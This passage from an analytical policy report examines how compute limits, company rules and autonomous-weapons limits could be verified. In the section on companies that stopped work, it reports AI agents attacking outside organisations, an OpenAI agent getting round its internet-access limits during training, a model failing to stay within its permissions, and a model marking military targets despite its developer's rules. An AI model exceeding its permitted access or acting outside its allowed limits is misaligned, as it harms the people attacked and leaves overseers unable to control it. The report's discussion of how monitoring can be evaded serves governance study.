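At each check, an inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the directory, copy its activity log and look for signs of tampering. Owners who did not want foreign inspectors in their buildings could send the selected servers to a neutral site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose top level adds short-notice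 visits and destructive tests of sample hardware. The scheme itself describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Records of what the chips computed

An inspection is useful only if the chip holds evidence. In Shavit's design, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the chip at random moments, about once every ten days on average. It would copy the part of the model's weights then in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and keep a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Inspectors can use it to confirm later that the owner has handed over the right file, but they can't reconstruct the file from it.

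The developer would also have to keep a transcript of each run, with the training data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. Inspectors would pick a few stretches at random, repeat the training from one saved version to the next, and see whether they reached nearly the same weights. They would use the hash on the chip to check that the transcript matched what the hardware had done.

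Researchers have already faked transcripts that pass some versions of this test. Shavit's version would have to withstand better-funded attempts, because a government might be willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost. He left a provably secure method to future work. Chips of the same type also run climate models and other non-AI programs. Firmware cannot reliably tell these from training, so some chips would need an exemption until somebody solved that problem.

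Cloud companies already hold cruder records, such as each customer's allocation logs and bills. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits that apply the compute formula to them. Providers would have to share information, because a customer could stay under the limit at each one while exceeding it overall. Such audits would work where the government can compel the provider, but they would not reassure a rival who suspected the provider and its government of working together.

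Chips could supply better evidence themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing the data to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. In a complete version of the scheme, chips would sign a certificate for every large computation, showing inspectors what code and data the computation had used.

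Baker and colleagues doubt that today's hardware could resist a government that had the chips in its own buildings. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in the products that it and AMD make for protecting computations. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

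Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this difficulty. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and power meters would show whether a cluster was working harder than its declared jobs required. Both could be added to chips already in use, though the most thorough taps would require new networking hardware. A small violation could go undetected within the data's margin of error, and precise coverage might take millions of devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at one point, the link between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to compare those records with the declared work.

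The simplest evidence would come from the people who build the models. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone on such a project might report a violation, contradict a colleague in an interview or talk to a foreign intelligence service. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, closely watched team, which becomes easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the programming.

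| Method | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International chip directory | Proposal | Chips already sold |
| Location checks | Commercial use on a small share of chips | Coarse, and run by the chipmaker |
| Satellites and power records | Available | Cannot show what chips compute |
| Physical inspection | Ready to use | Labour, and access to secret sites |
| Audits of cloud records | Records exist, but audits are a proposal | Work split among providers |
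| Repeating parts of a run | Research prototypes | Fake transcripts |
| Certificates made by chips | Limited versions exist | Hardware that hackers can break |
| Network taps and power meters | Mostly unbuilt for this purpose | Analysis and margins of error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready to use | Small, loyal teams |

According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need to develop and pilot the tools, and expert teams then need to try to break them, before manufacturers build and install them. In early 2025 most of the problems they list were getting little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in dedicated funding in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could be used at short notice, but expect secure features inside chips to take longer. Even with more money, those features would probably take years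 to matter, because new chips would first have to replace most of the ones in use.

### Hidden and scattered chips

Under any system of declarations, parties may suspect that a rival has left something out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres, so the assurance it gives depends on how much of the world's stock it covers. If ten million chips exist and the count misses 1%, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Inspectors of large plutonium plants face the same difficulty.

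Hiding 100,000 chips would still be expensive. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion, and the operator would have to supply them with 128 megawatts of power underground or inside some other industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues knew of underground data centres but no underground AI supercomputer. The builders, electricians and equipment suppliers would also all have to keep quiet.

An undeclared new chip factory would be more serious, because it could supply hidden sites for years. Shavit proposes tracking sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits. This should work while those machines come from a few known companies, but it would become less reliable as China learned to make its own.

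A developer could also spread a training run over many modest sites, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge is becoming more practical. Satellite searches would then be much less useful. Random checks of chips listed in a directory would be affected much less, since they select chips wherever they are. But if several companies each contributed a few chips, inspectors who audited one company at a time would see only a tiny share of the misuse. They would have to sample chips across the whole country, or the whole world, as if one company owned them all.

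The directory would not cover training on thousands of consumer machines, because governments would not register everyone's gaming computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these methods, does not cover consumer processors. Shavit considers policing personal computers unacceptable, so he accepts that monitors would miss training runs small enough to be done on consumer machines and old, unregistered chips.

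### Secrets inside the data centre

Companies and armed forces have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their AI models and training data, which can contain personal records or military intelligence. The methods above try to confirm compliance without revealing anything else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections can do this.

Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" with no connection to outside networks. The developer would load the real transcript there, the agreed test would run, and only the result would leave. Baker and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which the inspectors would supply and protect the machines and the developer would control everything that left the room. The developer would have given hashes of its records in advance, so it couldn't substitute a cleaner set during the inspection.

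Monitoring equipment, such as a power meter or network tap, could contain a hidden device for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, the two sides could agree on one simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the equipment. Baker and colleagues think this would be challenging but could work. On cost, Shavit suggests that developers would accept a system that added 1% to their computing bill much more readily than one that added 20%.

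No such technique conceals where the data centres are, and a directory of them would be a list of targets for any government considering the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. That precedent is weaker for data centres, because both countries also had missile submarines at sea that no list could locate, and a large data centre can't be hidden that way. The biggest sites are already visible from orbit, though, so a directory would mainly add to what a rival knows about the smaller ones.

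### Capability gained after training

A ceiling on training compute only partly limits what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues note that running many copies of a language model in parallel and choosing the best answer can improve its performance. A developer could therefore stay under the ceiling and make up some of the missing capability by using more compute when running the model.

Monitors could count that use too. The 100,000-chip cluster would do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a month-long training run accounts for only about 8% of its work for the year. Baker and colleagues designed their system to cover any activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months, including running finished models. Shavit thinks inference would be among the easier workloads to identify from his snapshots, because the chips hold the model's weights in memory. A developer that gets more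 capability this way needs more chips, which makes the activity easier to notice.

These checks would miss small-scale use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, and one copy may be enough to plan an attack or search for flaws in a rival's software. They also accept that small military models need other controls.

### Thresholds that lose their meaning

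A fixed limit on FLOP weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years. That is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Laws that use FLOP to decide which developers have legal duties weaken in the same way.

Checking also becomes harder as training needs less compute. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100,000 chips for 29 days, and the compute needed falls threefold each year. After 2.1 years, 10,000 of the same chips could produce it in 29 days, and after 4.2 years 1,000 could. If the world's stock stayed at ten million chips, the share that inspectors had to find would fall from 1% to 0.01% over those 4.2 years, and the random checks needed for 95% confidence would rise from about 300 to about 30,000. A hidden site would shrink from 128 megawatts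 to about 1.3, and the run would fall below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set as their minimum.

Besides lowering the limit every year, regulators could restrict chip manufacturing or large experiments with new algorithms, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly way to gain time. Their main reply is that no system can hold back a particular capability forever. Checks would instead cover the newest and largest models, so that governments could study what these models can do and prepare defences before the capability spread. Shavit makes a similar argument and adds that training runs near the frontier should remain detectable with few samples.

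Whether this reply is good enough depends on the danger. If the concern is that anyone might learn to make a biological weapon, a compute limit delays that by a few years. If the concern is that one major power might gain a decisive advantage over another, the frontier matters most, and a limit that moved with it could last longer. Even then, a developer with better methods than its rivals could build a stronger model within the same FLOP limit, and inspectors would find no violation.

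## What can rules on AI companies reach?

A developer that stays within a compute limit can still build a dangerous model, guard its weights badly or keep quiet about an accident. To deal with these problems, governments have to regulate companies as well as chips. Most proposals would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, allow outside audits, protect weights from theft and stop work when a system gets out of control.

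Each of these duties covers something that a chip count misses. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it can break into a power company's network, and counting chips doesn't stop a thief from copying its weights. A company can also halt a training run within hours, but a government can't easily get chips back once it has allowed their sale.

### Laws for frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risk. These developers must try to make their models misbehave in tests, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

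California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster that takes 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would pass the European threshold in about three days. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above $500 million.

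New York's RAISE Act makes similar demands and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has added a law on audits. None of these measures binds the armed forces of the government that adopted it.

| Instrument | Legal force | Why it doesn't bind the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU law | Excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California's frontier law | State law | Leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk |
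| New York's and Illinois's laws | State law | A state cannot regulate the federal military |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only companies made commitments |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers AI used only for military purposes, so a developer that sells one model to hospitals and to an army keeps its duties for the civilian product. The army benefits from whatever testing the developer did, but the Act does not govern what the army does with the model.

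The laws have begun to affect the companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair. In October it told Governor Newsom that it supported annual independent audits and a requirement for "effective shutdown controls". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks technical kill switches are redundant.

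### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into outside systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. A board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

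The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing, so each company can presumably choose both. The accord's signatories include most of the leading American developers, so it covers the frontier about as widely as the state laws do. But it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that on 2 June Trump created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, 17 months after revoking Joe Biden's order on AI. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, runs the testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. The companies and their auditors have no matching right to check how the military uses their models.

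### Companies that stopped work

Developers also halted work in 2026 without a legal order. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

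On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a pause that extended to other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

These episodes show that a developer can stop quickly when it thinks its own controls have failed. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop because its model had become too capable, while a rival carried on. Anthropic's policy suggests it might not. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race behave in roughly the same way.

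In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can carry out the rest of the plan alone. Competing firms that agree to slow down may break antitrust law unless a government gives them permission.

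AI company employees supported a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta had nonetheless delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators could see things that data-centre inspectors would miss, such as unreleased models and the results of failed tests, but they would do less to reassure a foreign government. Beijing would have to trust people whom American companies had let in, and would learn what they found only if Washington agreed to share it. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the US defense secretary who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, has urged caution about sharing such information and wants American negotiators to consider what they can expect to learn in return.

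### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the American military to two limits on the use of its model, Claude. The events are unusually well documented because the company sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in 2025. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department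 now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. That act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

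The government mainly argued that a supplier must not be able to interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He also said that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department asked for permission in real time. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable.

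Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the forbidden uses, whether mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. On this account, the two sides disagreed mostly about who should decide.

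Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore asking to refuse two kinds of work, and it accepted that it might lose the customer.

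Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company had little means of enforcing them. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic could still influence a model's behaviour through training, but that is an uncertain barrier too. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one military target in 73% of its responses to plain requests in a November test by the firm Vals AI, although Anthropic's rules announced on 8 October forbid using Claude to build targeting software.

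### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that officials were still seeking a contract with Anthropic the day after designating it a risk, when Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close". She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal.

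In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

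The courts differed largely because they were applying different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person". The majority in Washington concluded that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, but the dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice.

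The majority also gave more weight to the government's evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two examples: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would break its terms. In the record before Lin, the refusals came from the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Lin had found that Anthropic could change a deployed Claude only by supplying a whole new model, which the Pentagon would test before using.

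The Washington designation remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the California one (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

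### What a state can do about a reluctant supplier

The dispute hardly restricted the armed forces. Claude was still in US forces' targeting system when they attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, because the phase-out had only just begun. By September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, and this seems to have been true.

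One of them, OpenAI, said in a July 2026 statement that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". These limits look much like the terms over which Anthropic lost its contracts. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Whether OpenAI's clauses would stop an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful is still unclear. If they could, OpenAI would have the kind of veto Hegseth objected to; otherwise, they would add little to existing law.

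A refusal would have more force if every leading developer made it. That is conceivable, since some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the government could then turn back to the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use. He never carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide whether the law can force a company to hand over a model without its restrictions.

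The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also make such refusals rarer. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, told the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their warning is plausible, because the designation affected contractors that used Claude in defence work as well as Anthropic's own sales.

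Developers have more influence over who gets a new capability first. Anthropic restricted its cybersecurity model Mythos to selected organisations, some of which reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how serious they were. Still, parts of the same government that blacklisted the company are willing to go through its vetting to use the model.

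The contractual limits do little for relations between major powers. Washington can negotiate a clause away or escape it by changing suppliers, so the limits give Beijing no reason to feel safer. OpenAI has said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. A law would be harder to drop than a contract, though Congress could still exempt the armed forces or repeal it.

### Companies under the Chinese state

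Chinese developers also have legal duties, but their government can give them orders more directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they would exempt an army's internal systems. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to support state intelligence work. A Chinese firm could hardly sue the defence ministry over a contract and win, as Anthropic did in California.

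State power could also make a slowdown easier to impose in China. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, worth more than $30 billion, two days before trading was due to start. If the leadership ordered a halt to a training run, the developer would probably comply at least as fast. But outsiders would find it harder than in the United States to learn whether the order had been given, or whether the armed forces were exempt. Much of what is known about Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon comes from court records, which foreign governments can read.

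## How could limits on military uses of AI be checked?

A drone that a person steers and a drone that picks its own targets can be the same aircraft running different software. Inspectors could count every drone on an air base and still not know which software crews would load in a war. They could ask to read the code, but armed forces would refuse for fear of helping an enemy defeat the weapon. Even if inspectors found no autonomous software, crews could upload it as soon as the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible*. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, therefore thinks it is practically impossible to prove in advance that a drone won't pick its own targets.

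The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, took a similar view, calling arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it wanted research to change that. Scharre and Lamberth mention possible remedies, such as monitoring a weapon's software continuously or building the restriction into its hardware. Either would put a device inside the weapon, and the weapon's owner would have good reason to distrust that device.

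Secrecy is harder to keep during development. Gubrud and Altmann (2013, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*) expect powerful autonomous weapons to need long trials in fully autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. This is probably true of a new kind of swarm, but it is less true of a drone that has already flown thousands of missions under remote control, because engineers can test new targeting software on video from those missions.

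### Records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, proposed a treaty that would require a person to order each attack, rather than one based on what a weapon could do. A state suspected of breaking the treaty would have to show afterwards that a person had ordered the attack.

When an operator fired, the control station would save the data from just before the shot, including the video on the operator's screen, a camera view of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep that record. A sealed recorder would store only the time and a hash of the record, the kind of short code Shavit proposed for checking training runs. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because everyone would know its design. The station would then send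 the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which would also record when the weapon fired.

An international agency would collect the hashes during visits or over a secure link. If it later had doubts about an attack, it would ask for the original record and check it against the hash. The time recorded at the control station would have to be earlier than the time of firing, and the station's hash on the weapon would show that the station and weapon had been in contact. Altmann expects the agency to wait some months, though probably not much longer than a year, until the data could no longer help an enemy.

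The agency would see the hashes, the times and the records it asked for, but the targeting software would stay secret. In return, the state would have to register its remotely operated weapons, let inspectors onto its bases and eventually hand over combat video. A thief who stole the agency's database could see from the times stored with the hashes when and how often the state's crews had fired. Gubrud and Altmann overlook this when they say that the thief would find only gibberish.

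A hash can show that nobody altered a record, but it can't show that the record was accurate when it was made. If an officer just pressed a button to approve every target the software suggested, the records would still pass the check. A state might also use an autonomous weapon and keep no record of it. Auditors who drew records at random would never find that attack, just as they would never find a chip missing from the directory, so they would need outside evidence that it had happened.

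Altmann suggests watching for reactions that are too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. Suppose 600 drones hit separate targets within ten minutes, and an operator needs two minutes to judge each one. Each operator could judge five, so the attack would take 120 operators. If the records listed only 20, at least 500 of the strikes would need explaining.

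Limits are hardest to check when drones are jammed. A drone that has lost its link can't receive an order or a hash, and this is when commanders most want it to attack by itself. For drones that destroy themselves on impact, Altmann proposes that the aircraft send its data to the control station just before it strikes, but jamming would prevent that too.

Altmann considers the cost negligible because armed forces already record remote attacks. That is plausible for large drones flown from a control station, but less so for cheap ones flown from a trench. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the glass boxes or systematically studied how a state might cheat.

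### Limits on range, payload and area

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and the attachment points that hold missiles under a wing. Altmann prefers this in principle but thinks it is too late, because about 40 countries already own them. Nick Mottern of the Weaponized Drone Ban Treaty Campaign still wants a ban. He told the news agency IPS in July 2026 that every military will claim to have a human in ultimate control, even if AI finds the target, chooses the weapon and prepares the decision.

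Scharre and Lamberth suggest a narrower ban. If states were worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could prohibit arming any small drone, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But Ukraine and Russia have both built more than a million drones, and neither would give up a weapon it uses every day.

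Armed forces would have to reveal less to show that they were keeping to limits on performance. A drone whose battery lasts 30 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour can't strike anything more than 30 kilometres away, whatever its software does. An inspector could confirm this by examining the aircraft and its battery, and the owner would reveal only performance figures that an enemy could estimate from wreckage. Crews could fit a larger battery after the inspection, though, and the limit would only reduce the damage an autonomous drone could do and wouldn't show whether a person had chosen the target.

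The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has considered limits on the types of target, the duration and area of a mission, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, draft of 18 December 2025). Most of these limits are settings that someone enters before launch. A rival could spot a violation only if it knew the permitted area and hours, which no commander would announce before an attack. If the glass-box record included the settings, auditors could compare them with what the weapon did.

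### Tests and legal reviews

A common test standard would let governments judge one another's weapons by the same measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions, and to ensure that people can predict, trace and explain what the weapons do. In September 2026 one delegation told the expert group that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a UN transcript.

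Such tests are expensive because they need many trials. Suppose a treaty allowed a weapon to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank no more than once in 1,000 encounters. To be 95% confident that the weapon met this limit, testers would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). They would have to start again after a major software update. The results would also reveal the conditions in which the weapon fails, which would be useful to a rival. States are therefore more likely to share test methods than results. Sharing methods could prevent accidents, but a foreign government would still not know which software was in the weapon when it fired.

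In a legal weapons review, a state's own lawyers check a new weapon against the laws of war. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how this works in the United States. The reviewers ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether any specific legal restriction applies, and whether crews need special training or rules of engagement. A Pentagon directive also requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Inspectors could check this time limit by timing the weapon in a trial.

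Under the UN draft, states would review their new weapons, and review them again after any change that significantly affected how they choose and attack targets. But states would share information voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy, and it would cover their legal practices, not their findings on particular weapons. Each state would also investigate its own incidents. Other states would therefore see only what a weapon's owner chose to show them. The reviews are still worth having because they give a state's own officials a chance to stop a bad weapon before crews receive it, but they would do little to reassure China and the United States about each other's weapons.

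### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

Investigators can collect evidence from a battlefield without the attacker's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that so many drones now fall that investigators have plenty to examine. If a drone couldn't receive commands, it probably chose its own target. Ukrainian investigators concluded this about a drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators have to check for a cable as well as an antenna, because both sides in the war in Ukraine steer some drones through optical fibre. The drone's memory may also hold flight logs, images and video.

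Kallenborn also treats the lack of a special AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. This goes too far, since the Phalanx gun was firing by itself decades before such chips existed. Behaviour can also mislead, because a large group of drones following programmed GPS routes may look like a swarm making its own decisions.

The attacker can hide a good deal by encrypting the drone's memory or fitting a charge that destroys it. In March 2021 a UN report said that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. The case is still in dispute years later. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says that in current wars, too, public information often doesn't establish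 how far people were involved in a particular attack.

### Banning attacks on people or requiring human control

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording is close to that of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a soldier on a motorcycle, but most soldiers would understand the rule without legal advice.

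Human control is much harder to define. UN transcripts of the September 2026 talks record Türkiye saying that references to control should not mean constant direct control over a weapon. They also record Israel arguing that the people planning an attack have already made the critical judgement once they choose a specific target. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", contentious and explores directives that commanders would write before deployment. If such a directive counted as control, a drone sent with written instructions to search for tanks might satisfy a rule requiring it. Gubrud and Altmann asked in 2013 whether an American operator "selects" a target by moving a cursor over it or just by saying "Go".

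A ban on autonomous attacks on people draws a clearer line than a duty of human control, but it is not easier to check. A treaty that banned only those attacks would still let a pilot attack people by remote control, so investigators would have to prove both that the victim was the target and that software had chosen him. Finding software in the wreckage that recognises people would not prove this, because a weapon designed to spare civilians has to recognise people too. A duty of human control would at least produce records. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but thinks a requirement of accountable human control could be verified.

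Human control of weapons could be checked only if the treaty defines control as something a camera or log can capture. Gubrud and Altmann suggest requiring one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. They also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could not verify how a commander reached that judgment, and armies that use AI to draw up target lists would not accept this second requirement.

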